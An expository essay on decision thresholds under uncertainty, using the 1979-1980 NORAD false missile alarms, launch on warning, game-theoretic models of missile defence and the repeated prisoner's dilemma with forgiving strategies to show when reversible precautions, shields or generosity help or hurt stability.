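The threshold formula covers a choice between waiting and responding. Positive control adds a third option, holding, which means taking a protective step while leaving the final decision open. Suppose F, the cost of a false alarm, is still 200 and M, the cost of a missed threat, is still 1,000. Suppose also that holding costs 5 in fuel and lost sleep if the other side is harmless, and 50 if it is hostile, because an agent that has only taken precautions does somewhat worse than one that responded at once.

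| | Other is harmless | Other is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1,000 |
| Hold | 5 | 50 |
| Respond | 200 | 0 |

If p is the probability of hostility, the expected loss is 1,000p from waiting, 5(1 − p) + 50p from holding, and 200(1 − p) from responding. Holding is better than waiting when:

p > 5 / (5 + 950), or about 0.5%

Responding is better than holding when:

p > 195 / (195 + 50), or about 80%

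Without the option to hold, the agent does nothing when the probability of a threat is below 16.7% and responds irreversibly when it is higher. With that option, it holds as a precaution from about 0.5% and doesn't respond irreversibly until about 80%. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is 100 from waiting, 180 from responding and 9.5 from holding. If 1% of the agents it meets are hostile, the likelihood ratio needed to justify the irreversible response rises from about 20 to 386.

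The second threshold uses the same formula with different numbers. For an agent that is already holding, the loss from not responding to a real attack is 50 instead of 1,000, and a mistaken response loses 195 more than continuing to hold. So a reversible step can lower M even for an agent that could not survive an attack unprepared.

Holding helps only if it substantially reduces the loss from an attack. If it cut the loss only from 1,000 to 900, the agent would hold when the probability of an attack was between about 5% and 18%. Above that, it would take the irreversible step, on nearly as little evidence as before.

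The low first threshold is also awkward where 1% of agents are hostile, because an agent that starts holding at a 0.5% chance of hostility should then hold against everybody before it has any evidence. A precaution worth taking on a faint warning may be worth taking permanently. The Air Force did something like this for much of the 1960s, when it kept some armed bombers in the air around the clock.

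### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The American warning system also responded in stages. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly with Canada, collected data from satellites and radars and sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. When the data looked suspicious, officers at these posts held a conference call, and if they were still suspicious, they moved to a more senior one. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the false alarms and described the three levels of call, and how often officers had used each, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

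| Conference | What happens | Calls, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers evaluate the data | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers join, and forces take first steps to survive an attack | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior leaders join, including the president | 0 |

On 9 November 1979, screens at all the main command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation had somehow reached the live displays. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, adds in *A Nuclear False Alarm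 that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that bomber crews went to their aircraft and missile crews went on higher alert. The doubt lasted less than six minutes according to one official summary, and eight according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers rang NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still ordered the alert crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines. When the display cleared, the head of the command had them shut the engines down but stay in their aircraft. Then other screens showed new missiles, in different numbers. The president's command plane taxied into position at its base near Washington and stopped there. The bomber crews went back to barracks 33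 minutes after the first false display.

The cause was a 46-cent chip that was replacing some of the zeros with twos in a test message. NORAD constantly sent this message to the other posts to check its lines, and it had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. To find the fault, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration, and on the afternoon of 6 June the false warning recurred. Bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that the president's command plane did not move and that officers dealt with the alarm without a threat assessment conference. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit office, GAO, lists such a conference for that day, which would make five conferences instead of four.

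In June the officers had three reasons to doubt their screens. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The duty controller had already started the bombers' engines, and Hart and Goldwater thought he was right to do so because bombers have only minutes to escape.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack in any given year was one in a thousand. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is about 2.7 a year, so a warning serious enough for one had, before anyone looked more closely, about one chance in 2,700 of being real. Starting engines at those odds makes sense because losing the bombers on the ground would surely be more than 2,700 times as bad as half an hour of fuel and disturbed sleep, but it would be absurd to fire a missile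 that could not be recalled.

Afterwards the Strategic Air Command raised its lowest threshold slightly. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any indication of a missile attack. Under most conditions, he now first had to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors. NORAD also removed the space for the number of missiles from its test message.

Almost everything the forces did in these alarms was easy to undo, but one precaution went ahead after the reason for it had gone. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Such a conference automatically triggers other precautions, and a command plane in the Pacific took off and stayed up for several hours, although NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

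Changing a person's mind may also be harder than recalling an aircraft. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, recorded a story he had heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski's military assistant rang him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, although no weapon had moved irreversibly. He was a minute away from calling the president when a third call told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, although the hour would also fit the alarm of 3 June.

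Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had "in no way" been close to nuclear war, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". What the forces did fits the senators' view better, since no bomber took off and nobody called the final conference. But all these alarms came when no military crisis was under way. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied them, argues that officers might have launched the bombers, or done worse, if the same false data had arrived during a confrontation or a Soviet missile test.

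The false alarms also show only that holding fire does little harm when the other side is not attacking. Nobody knows how many bombers would have escaped a real attack, and the senators doubted whether officers busy tracing a fault would have recognised a real attack that followed it.

### Launching missiles on warning

A missile in a silo can't take off and wait. Soviet land-based missiles would have needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and submarine-launched missiles would have needed less. A president could fire the American missiles before they were hit, which is called launch on warning, or wait out the attack and retaliate with whatever weapons were left. In the late 1970s American planners wrote a version of the first option, "launch under attack", into their war plans. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer and leading scholar of nuclear command, thought this weakened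 an older safeguard, the insistence on confirming an attack before responding.

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that good warning and weapons that can survive a surprise attack are partly substitutes, since either can convince an enemy that retaliation will follow. They also compete for the same money. He preferred to spend it on survival, because leaders whose force depends on warning face an "awful choice" at every alarm. They can act quickly and risk starting a war by mistake, or wait and risk losing the force. A leader may also be too indecisive, or too wise, to act as fast as the plan requires.

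In the formula, F for a mistaken missile launch is an unnecessary nuclear war. If submarines that the enemy cannot find would survive an attack, M is only the loss of what the silo missiles would have added to the retaliation. Suppose F is 99 times M, so that the threshold is 99%. Starting from one chance in 2,700, the president would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 250,000. Two independent sensors could supply it if each had a ratio of a little over 500. The American system uses two kinds, satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars that track the missile itself. But the sources must be independent. In November 1979 several command posts received warning of the same false attack because the same computer had sent it to all of them, so their agreement was very weak evidence that the attack was real.

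According to the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States keeps the ability to launch while an attack is under way but does not rely on doing so, because its forces as a whole are meant to withstand a first strike and still retaliate. The president decides whether to launch, and nothing in the published policy forbids launching on warning.

The bombers, which leaders could recall after takeoff, came off daily alert in 1991. About 400 missiles in silos remain ready to fire within minutes, and they can't be recalled once launched. Critics want the missiles taken off alert as well, so that no false warning could lead to a launch. Supporters of the current policy answer that putting them back on alert in a crisis would look like preparation for an attack.

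### Precautions that look like attacks

In the spring of 1958, the Soviet Union made a similar complaint about bombers to the United Nations Security Council. A United Press story had suggested that American bombers set off for Russia in large numbers whenever radar operators saw something odd. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, pointed out that meteors appear on Soviet radar too. He said that if Soviet bombers also took off in response, the two fleets might meet over the Arctic, and each would naturally conclude that the other was attacking.

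American officials replied that such flights had been only planned exercises, and that bombers would not set off on warnings that were so often false. Wohlstetter agreed that the story was inaccurate but warned against dismissing the Soviet charges as propaganda. Positive control protects against a lost message between a commander and his crews, but it does not help an observer in Moscow know that the crews of approaching planes intend to turn back.

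The three-option calculation can include this danger. Suppose each hold has a one in a hundred chance of frightening a harmless rival into an attack that causes a loss of 1,000. This raises the expected loss from holding against a harmless rival from 5 to 15, and the probability of hostility at which holding becomes better than waiting rises from 0.5% to about 1.6%. The threshold for the irreversible response barely changes. An agent whose precaution might alarm a rival should therefore use it less readily, but still has good reason to keep it as a step between waiting and attacking.

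Schelling replied more optimistically that the Soviet government could assume the most likely reason for an American attack was fear of a Soviet one. If part of the American force was safely in the air, the Americans had less to fear and were less likely to strike in haste, so the Soviet Union could also relax a little. This argument works only if the observer believes the other side's motive is preemptive. A government that suspects a predatory motive will see the same bombers as a larger threat.

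Precautions are safer if an observer is unlikely to notice or misread them. Starting bombers' engines on an airfield in Nebraska is much less alarming than flying them north. In June 1980 NORAD did not launch fighters, although it had the previous November. Even so, when reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and raise their own, setting off a chain reaction, a defence official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

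There is little evidence on how Moscow read these alerts at the time. Five days after the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American newspapers had already reported the alarm by then, and it isn't clear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed anything earlier. Washington replied that Brezhnev's message was inaccurate and unacceptable.

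A more ambitious remedy is to prepare ways of proving that a precaution is only a precaution. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling distinguished between an inspection system that catches a guilty party and one that lets an innocent party show its innocence. It may be very hard to build a radar that always detects bombers trying to sneak past, but it is easier to build one that can identify bombers whose crews want to be seen, and in a false alarm both sides want that. He suggested designing flight plans in advance so that crews could show themselves to the other side's radar if they had to. Observers already in the country for another purpose, such as checking a ban on nuclear tests, could also report what they saw. Neither method would help against a government that really was attacking, since it would have every reason to fake the display.

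### Accidents during standing alerts

Keeping a precaution in place all the time creates a different danger. On 17 January 1966 an American bomber on airborne alert collided with the tanker refuelling it above the Spanish village of Palomares. Seven airmen died and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over the fields, and the navy took about 80 days to recover another from the sea. Two years later a fire broke out aboard another bomber, which crashed on the sea ice near the Thule air base in Greenland with four more bombs and contaminated the area. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion. After Thule the Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert.

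In 1960, Schelling accepted, for the sake of argument, that airborne alert would cause more accidents than keeping bombers ready on the ground, but he denied that this must make accidental war more likely. "Accidents do not cause war", he wrote. "Decisions cause war." With some bombers already safe in the air, a leader who hears of an unexplained explosion has less need to decide at once.

Thule is a harder case for this reply. The bomber that crashed there was assigned to watch the base's missile warning radar, so that commanders could tell a broken radar from a destroyed one. Sagan points out that if the plane had hit the radar, commanders might have lost contact with both at once, just as they expected to in an attack. The precaution could then have produced evidence that seemed to justify an irreversible response.

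Permanent alerts are also expensive. Keeping a third of America's bombers constantly in the air and ready for combat would have cost an enormous amount. Many people in the late 1950s believed this was already happening, but Wohlstetter worked out from congressional hearings that the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4% of the time, including flights without bombs.

In the three-option calculation, an agent facing a 1% base rate should hold permanently if holding against a harmless party carries a loss of 5. If accidents and wear raise that loss to 10, the threshold for holding rises to just over 1%, and the agent should wait for some evidence first. Ending airborne alert was a similar change from holding permanently to waiting for evidence. But bombers on the ground have to get away in time, so their crews must react to almost any sign of missiles. This is one reason a faulty chip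 could send them running to their aircraft twice in a week in 1980.

### Precautions that cannot last

A country that saves its most demanding precautions for emergencies has to consider how long it can sustain them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked what "getting ready" could mean for a force that was already trying to be ready every day. He answered that it means doing the things a country can't do all the time. A country can put extra bombers in the air for a day or two. It can ground all commercial flights, which makes enemy aircraft easier to pick out on radar, but it can't give up civil aviation for good. It can also move people into shelters, but they eventually have to come out.

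The cost of holding depends on how long the doubt lasts. Suppose each hour of holding against a harmless rival costs 5. If the doubt takes 20 hours to settle, holding costs 100 and is the best option only when the probability that the rival is hostile is between about 10% and 67%, compared with 0.5% to 80% for a one-hour hold. If it takes 40 hours, holding costs 200, as much as a false alarm, and no longer has any advantage over responding at once. A reversible step is therefore most useful when better evidence will arrive soon, as it did within minutes in the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

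When both sides are on emergency alert, standing down is difficult even after the original alarm proves false. Each may be safe from surprise for the moment, but whichever relaxes first gives the other a chance to attack. Staying on alert is also dangerous, because tired crews with armed weapons have more accidents and misread more signals. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling proposed a "synchronized relaxation", in which the two sides would stand down in matching stages and temporarily admit observers they would normally refuse. He wanted each government to work out an acceptable schedule beforehand, because in a crisis they might have only hours to agree on one.

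## Missile defence and the danger that protection encourages attack

An interceptor that can stop an aggressor's missile can also stop a missile fired in retaliation. A country that protects itself against surprise attack may therefore have less to fear from starting a war. Jervis warned that a state which would lose little in a lasting conflict leaves others "few hostages for its good behavior", meaning that they have little to threaten it with.

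Jervis preferred a state that loses little if a rival exploits it, for instance by cheating on an arms treaty, but suffers badly if cooperation breaks down for good. Such a state can wait for clear evidence of hostility and still has good reason not to start a conflict. He thought states are close to this position when defending is easier than attacking, or when neither side can protect itself from the other's retaliation.

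A missile shield reduces the losses from both a surprise attack and a long war. This makes a surprise attack easier to survive but also makes a long war easier to fight, and a model is needed to determine which effect is larger.

### One country with a shield

*Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) models two countries that simultaneously choose each period whether to stay peaceful or attack. Once either attacks, both fight in every later period. Suppose peace is worth 3 per period to each country, war is worth 1, and a successful surprise attack is worth 5 in the period it happens.

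Whether an attack pays depends on how much the attacker cares about the future. The discount factor, δ, measures this. A payoff one period away counts for δ times as much as the same payoff today, so a patient country has a δ close to 1. Permanent peace is worth 3/(1 − δ). A surprise attack brings 5 at once and then war for ever, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) today. Peace is at least as good when:

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

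This simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5.

If one country acquires a shield that raises its war payoff from 1 to 2, its condition for keeping the peace becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 3δ, or δ ≥ 0.67. For a country with a δ of 0.6, peace is worth 7.5, and the shield raises the value of an attack from 6.5 to 8. The attack is worth more because the war that follows is a milder punishment, although the surprise itself brings no more than before.

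In this version of the model, each country knows exactly what the other will do. Neither fears a surprise attack, so the loss from suffering one does not affect the result, and a shield owned by one side can only do harm.

### Adding fear to the model

Chassang and Padró i Miquel give shields a fairer test by letting each country form its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth in the current period. Neither country knows the other's estimate, so each has to consider that the other may be about to attack, perhaps out of the same worry. This introduces the preemptive motive, which matters even when the errors are tiny.

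The result fits the threshold formula, with payoffs added up over all future periods. F is what a country loses from a false alarm, which here means attacking a peaceful rival instead of keeping the peace. M is what it loses from a missed threat, which means waiting when the rival attacks. The model's condition for peace is that the product of the two countries' F values exceeds the product of their M values. This is equivalent to their thresholds adding up to more than 100%.

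Suppose δ is 0.75 and a surprised country gets −2 in the period of the attack. Peace is worth 12 and a surprise attack 8, so F is 4. M is 3, the difference between fighting from the start (1) and being surprised (−2). Each country's threshold is 57%. The two thresholds add up to 114%, and peace can last.

Now one country builds a shield that raises its war payoff to 2 and its payoff when surprised to 0. Its M falls from 3 to 2, as its builders intended. But its F falls from 4 to 1, because an attack followed by a milder war is now worth 11. Its threshold drops to 33%, so it needs less evidence before it attacks, even though a missed threat would harm it less. The two thresholds add up to 90%, and peace breaks down. If the shield also cut the rival's gain from a surprise attack from 5 to 4, the rival's threshold would rise to 62.5%, still too little to preserve peace.

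The shield reduces M only in the first period of a war, since later periods are the same whoever started it, but it reduces F in all the later periods. Leaving aside its effect on the rival's gains, a shield makes peace easier to sustain only if it raises a surprised country's first-period payoff by more than it would raise that country's total payoff from a war that both sides started together. If the shield raises the war payoff by 1 per period, the increase in that total is 2 when δ is 0.5, 4 when δ is 0.75, and 10 when δ is 0.9. In the example, a shield could raise a surprised country's first-period payoff by at most 4, because a gain of 4 would already make being surprised no worse than entering a war that both sides started together.

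Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a shield on one side will tend to destabilise peace between patient countries. Such countries can still remain at peace, because their patience gives peace a wide margin and the shield removes only part of it. When δ is 0.9, the shield in the example lowers its owner's threshold from 84% to 78%, and peace survives easily.

They allow an exception for a defence that helps the victim of a surprise attack much more than it helps anyone else. A hardened silo comes close to this, because it matters most to a country whose missiles are still on the ground when the attack arrives. A shield over cities is just as useful to a country that fired first as to its victim.

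### When both sides have the same protection

If both countries in the first example had shields, and each shield also cut the other side's gain from surprise from 5 to 4, the discount factor needed for peace would return to 0.5. Giacomello and Lambertini (2016), in *Defensive Weapons and Star Wars*, reach a similar result with a different model. They reject the assumption that a war would last for ever, because nuclear powers could destroy each other in the first exchange. In their model, an attack brings one round of punishment, and then both sides return to peace.

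Equal shields then don't change how patient countries must be to keep the peace, because they weaken the attack and the punishment in the same proportion. Unequal shields mean that the better-protected country must be more patient. If each country values the harm it does to the other as much as it dislikes the harm it suffers, peace without shields requires a discount factor of 0.25. If only one country has a shield, and it removes 30% of the damage, that country's required discount factor rises to 0.51. If the shield removes half the damage, the requirement rises to 1, so a shielded country that discounts the future at all would not keep the peace. The rival becomes more peaceful, but that doesn't help if the shielded country attacks.

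A defensive advantage shared by all states is less worrying than one held by a single side. In the model presented in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when attacking is difficult for everyone, because they can then deter attacks with few arms.

Making countries more vulnerable does not always make them more peaceful. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) models the effect of both sides acquiring more weapons. Without fear in the model, peace becomes safer as war becomes worse, but with fear, the effect depends on who suffers most. Suppose new weapons add 4 to the losses of a surprised country but only 1 to the losses of an attacker or a country that enters the war at the same time as its rival. In the example with thresholds of 57%, F would rise from 4 to 5 and M from 3 to 6. Both thresholds would fall to 45%,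 and peace would fail.

They suggest that semi-automatic weapons may have had this effect in African civil wars. Nuclear weapons may be different because they can destroy both sides so completely that it hardly matters who fired first, so neither side has much reason to rush. This holds only if the victim's weapons survive the first strike. If an enemy could destroy them on the ground, nuclear weapons would produce the same fear as semi-automatic weapons.

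### The argument over the ABM Treaty

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against long-range missiles. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2022), an American think tank critical of this approach, says the treaty was meant to keep both populations vulnerable. The United States then abandoned Safeguard, a system President Nixon had approved in 1969. According to *Putin and Missile Defense Malaise*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, Safeguard was mainly meant to defend the retaliatory forces. The treaty therefore restricted even the kind of defence Schelling favoured, which protects weapons and leaves cities exposed.

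President Reagan reopened the argument in 1983 with a plan for defences that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His supporters argued that the defences would also stabilise the relationship with the Soviet Union. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general then at RAND, doubted this and tried to calculate the effect on stability. He describes the work in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008).

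Kent and his colleagues defined each country's cost of war as the share of its own people and industry destroyed plus 0.3 times the share of the enemy's that survived. If each side lost 70%, the cost to each would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.79. They divided each country's cost of striking first by its cost of striking second, and multiplied the two ratios to get an index of first-strike stability. An index of 1 means neither side gains by striking first. If striking first cut each country's cost from 0.79 to 0.60, the index would be about 0.58.

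In an earlier calculation, Kent and Randall DeValk showed how equal defences could create a motive for attack. They assumed that the United States had 5,000 missile warheads, the Soviet Union had 7,000, and each side's defence could stop 3,800.

| | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads fired at the other side's silos | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Warheads that reach the silos | 1,200 | 0 |
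| Warheads the victim has left to retaliate | 3,800 | 7,000 |
| Retaliating warheads that get through | 0 | 3,200 |

Without defences, the 3,000 American warheads on submarines could have reached the Soviet Union even after a Soviet first strike. With equal defences, the Soviet Union could have escaped missile retaliation entirely, but only by attacking first, which Kent called "conditional survival". It had this option because it had far more warheads accurate enough to destroy silos than the United States did. So Giacomello and Lambertini's reassuring result about equal shields may not hold when the two sides' offensive forces are unequal.

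The numbers were invented for illustration and leave out bombers, which missile defences can't stop. Kent thought the United States would have to rely heavily on its bombers while both sides built their defences. It would also have to build its defences almost twice as fast as the Soviet Union to keep its rival from reaching conditional survival.

There was also little instability for defences to reduce. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found that the forces of the time gave neither side undue reason to strike first. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded that a nationwide defence on either side would generally reduce stability. They thought a smaller defence might stop an accidental launch or a third country's attack without doing so, but the first phase of the planned American system seemed too large.

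Kent's index measures the preemptive motive well. It rates the situation as fairly stable when only one side has a strong shield, because then neither side's losses depend much on who strikes first. But because the index doesn't compare war with peace, it misses the predatory motive that Jervis worried about.

### The case for defences

Reagan complained that without defences, a country's survival depends on its enemy's restraint. Deterrence may have worked for decades, but nobody can guarantee that it will hold in every crisis, and a country that relies on it has no protection if it fails. The American government has also argued that a missile shield threatens nobody because it only reduces the damage from an incoming strike. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model counters that claim, since the incoming strike may be retaliation for the shielded country's own attack.

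Peters (2026) argues in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* that mutual vulnerability no longer makes sense now that the United States faces both Russia and China, because any two of the three could combine to gain a first-strike advantage over the third. He adds that an enemy might think it could aim a limited attack so carefully that an almost undefended United States would be afraid to respond.

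The danger that two enemies might combine is mainly a reason to make American retaliatory forces harder to destroy, and submarines and mobile missiles can do that without protecting cities. The risk of a limited attack is a better argument for missile defence. A defence that could stop ten missiles but not a thousand would make a small attack much less useful as a threat, while still leaving the United States exposed to full retaliation if it started a war.

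Such a defence is difficult to keep limited. *Strategic Defenses* (2019) records that in 1991 three American senators proposed a "limited" system of 700 to 1,200 interceptors. A rival also has to plan for the defences its opponent might build next, especially if one side's first strike could leave many more missiles for retaliation than the other's.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and had 44 interceptors for long-range missiles by 2017, far too few to stop a Russian attack. No nuclear war followed, but a shield that small hardly tested the objection. Russia did develop new weapons to get past defences, and in 2018 President Putin presented them as a response to the American withdrawal. According to NIPP (2025), the United States had long stayed vulnerable to Russian and Chinese attack to avoid such an arms race, or a strike by a frightened opponent. In 2025 President Trump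 ordered a much more ambitious shield, later named Golden Dome, that is meant to work against Russia and China too. If it succeeds, the objection will apply more strongly.

Scholars still disagree about the effects of missile defence. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite a 2003 article by the political scientist Robert Powell as showing that defences can make their owner more assertive, while Giacomello and Lambertini list the same article among those that dispute the claim that shields are destabilising.

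### Helping only the victim

A shield is dangerous because it protects a country even if that country started the war. Chassang and Padró i Miquel instead recommend a defensive alliance, in which a third country fights on a member's side only if another country attacked first. They give NATO as an example.

In the earlier example, with δ at 0.75, suppose the ally's help raises the victim's payoff by 0.5 in each period of the war after the first, and lowers the aggressor's by the same amount. The member's M falls from 3 to 1.5, but its F stays at 4 because it gets no help in a war it starts. Its threshold therefore rises from 57% to 73%. The rival's threshold also rises, to 65%, because the ally's help lowers the payoff from attacking a member. A shield would have needed a larger effect on M to do as well, and would also have made aggression more attractive.

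The ally has to know who attacked first. If it can't tell and helps its partner in every war, it works like a shield. In the example, the member's F would fall to 2.5 while its M stayed at 3, and its threshold would drop to 45%, lower than if it had no ally. An aggressor therefore has good reason to stage a provocation or to begin with attacks that are hard to trace. Chassang and Padró i Miquel see this problem in American relations with Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which replaced a mutual defence treaty, deliberately left out a promise of collective defence.

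Peacekeepers who arrive late and stop the fighting without taking sides present a similar problem. If countries know exactly what to expect from each other, a promise to end the war after a while only shortens the aggressor's punishment. But Chassang and Padró i Miquel's companion paper shows that the same promise can help when fear is a motive for attack, because it also shortens the victim's suffering. It helps most when the victim's position keeps getting worse during the war. Where victims can recover and hit back effectively, late intervention may protect the aggressor more than the victim.

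Money can sometimes provide the security that an ally would. Jervis's example is a 1970s proposal for Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, which a white minority then ruled. Many white residents might have been willing to stay under a new government if most of the others stayed. But anyone who left late in a mass departure would get little for a house or farm, so each had reason to leave early. The proposed "safety net" guaranteed a fair price to those who left. Jervis pointed out that this payment could persuade people to stay, since they would no longer have to leave early to get a fair price.

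Suppose a family's life in the country is worth 100 if the others stay. Selling early brings 80, and selling after everyone else has rushed to leave brings 20. Leaving needlessly therefore loses the family 20 (F), and staying too long loses it 60 (M), so it should leave once it thinks the chance of a rush is above 25%. A guaranteed price of 70 cuts M to 10 and raises the threshold to 67%. The guarantee does nothing for a family that sells early, which already gets 80. Deposit insurance calms bank customers in the same way.

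However, the amount matters, because a guarantee of 110 would make leaving better than staying even if nobody else left. Owners would also have to believe that the guarantor could pay them all at once, because most of the claims would arrive together.

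## Repeated games with mistakes: which payoffs make players slow to retaliate

In the missile-shield model, one attack starts a war that never ends. Trading partners and neighbours can usually go back to cooperating after one of them does harm, and the harm is often an accident, such as a lost message or a late delivery. Game theorists study these relationships with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff in that round, but the players will probably meet again, so each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

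In the version with errors, a player who means to cooperate sometimes defects by accident, or the reverse. The other player sees the move but not the intention behind it. The usual letters for the four payoffs, with the values that textbooks often give them, are:

- T = 5, the temptation to defect against a cooperator
- R = 3, the reward when both cooperate
- P = 1, the punishment when both defect
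- S = 0, the payoff for cooperating while the other defects

### How one accident becomes a feud

A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's last move. Two such players would cooperate forever if neither made a mistake. If A defects by accident, B copies the defection in the next round while A copies B's earlier cooperation. A then retaliates, and B cooperates again. They take turns defecting until another accident interrupts them. That accident may turn a retaliation into cooperation and end the feud, or it may turn a cooperative move into a defection, after which both players defect in every round.

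If two tit for tat players each get 1% of their moves wrong, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds, and the feud it starts lasts about another 50, until the next mistake. In the long run each player cooperates half the time and earns 2.25 per round, the average of the four payoffs, instead of 3. Rarer mistakes don't raise this average, because the feuds last proportionally longer. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit for tat does drastically worse even when mistakes are arbitrarily rare.

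His remedy was generous tit for tat, in which a player always cooperates after the other has cooperated, and still cooperates with a fixed probability g after the other has defected. If g is 1/3, an accident leads to two retaliations on average before one player forgives. When 1% of moves go wrong, this generosity raises the average payoff from 2.25 to about 2.97.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund arrived at the same strategy in 1992 by simulating evolution. They let many strategies play each other with occasional errors, and those that earned more became more common. Players who nearly always defected took over first, and players close to tit for tat then displaced them. Much later, players who forgave about a third of defections replaced everyone else. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) found that still more generous strategies succeed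 when players deal only with their neighbours.

### The limit on generosity

A player who forgives too readily invites exploitation. Suppose an opportunist meets a partner who uses generous tit for tat, accidents are rare, and later rounds count as much as the present one. The opportunist could defect in every round. The partner would then cooperate with probability g, and the opportunist would average gT + (1 − g)P, while steady cooperation would bring R. Constant defection doesn't pay if:

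g ≤ (R − P) / (T − P)

The opportunist could also defect once and then go back to cooperating. This gains T − R at first. In the next round the partner retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the opportunist gets S instead of R. A single defection doesn't pay if T − R is at most (1 − g)(R − S), which rearranges to:

g ≤ 1 − (T − R) / (R − S)

The ceiling on generosity is the lower of the two limits:

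g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two limits are 1/3 and 1/2. The lower one applies, so a player can safely forgive up to one defection in three. Molander derived this ceiling in 1985, and Nowak and Sigmund's simulation ended with a forgiveness rate close to it.

### Raising the payoff of the exploited player

The ceiling assumes that the opportunist knows how the partner will respond. A player who meets a stranger also has to decide whether to risk cooperating. Suppose the stranger either uses tit for tat or always defects. We ignore errors for now and again set the discount factor δ to 0.75.

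The textbook values of R, P and T match those of peace, war and a surprise attack in the missile-shield example, so F is again 4. M is smaller here. A player who starts by cooperating against a constant defector gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round and then defects too, so M is P − S, or 1. The player should therefore cooperate unless the chance of facing a constant defector is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80%.

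Cooperation is the less risky choice if it pays better when the two kinds of partner are equally likely, which means that F is at least as large as M. This happens when:

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P) / (T − S)

With the textbook payoffs, the patience needed (δ) is 0.60. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) derived this critical value from a set of axioms in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. It is stricter than the standard condition, which also appears in the missile-shield model without fear. The standard condition requires only that δ be at least (T − R)/(T − P), or 0.50, and does not depend on S.

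The table compares three ways of improving the payoffs by half a point for both players.

| Change | Ceiling on forgiveness | Patience needed for cooperation to be less risky | Threshold at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.60 | 80% |
| S rises to 0.5 | 20% | 0.56 | 89% |
| T falls to 4.5 | 50% | 0.56 | 82% |
| R rises to 3.5 | 57% | 0.50 | 86% |

Raising S has two opposite effects. It halves M, so a player can reasonably take a chance on a stranger who is more likely to be hostile. But an offender who goes back to cooperating also receives S while the victim retaliates, so the punishment is milder and the victim has to retaliate more often to deter the next offence. At the new ceiling of 1/5, an accident leads to four retaliations on average instead of two. The missile shield had the same weakness, because it also made war less harmful to whoever had started it.

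The problem is worse for less patient players. If δ is 0.75, the limit set by a single opportunistic defection falls from 1/3 to 1/9. If S is 0.5, even a player who never forgives can't deter that defection with one round of retaliation and would need a longer punishment.

Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, predict that players can be more forgiving when cooperation is less risky. This runs opposite to the effect on the ceiling, which concerns one particular form of punishment. Lowering T or raising R avoids the conflict, since either change reduces the patience needed and leaves more room for forgiveness. Compensating only innocent victims, as a defensive alliance does, would also avoid it.

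### Leniency and forgiveness

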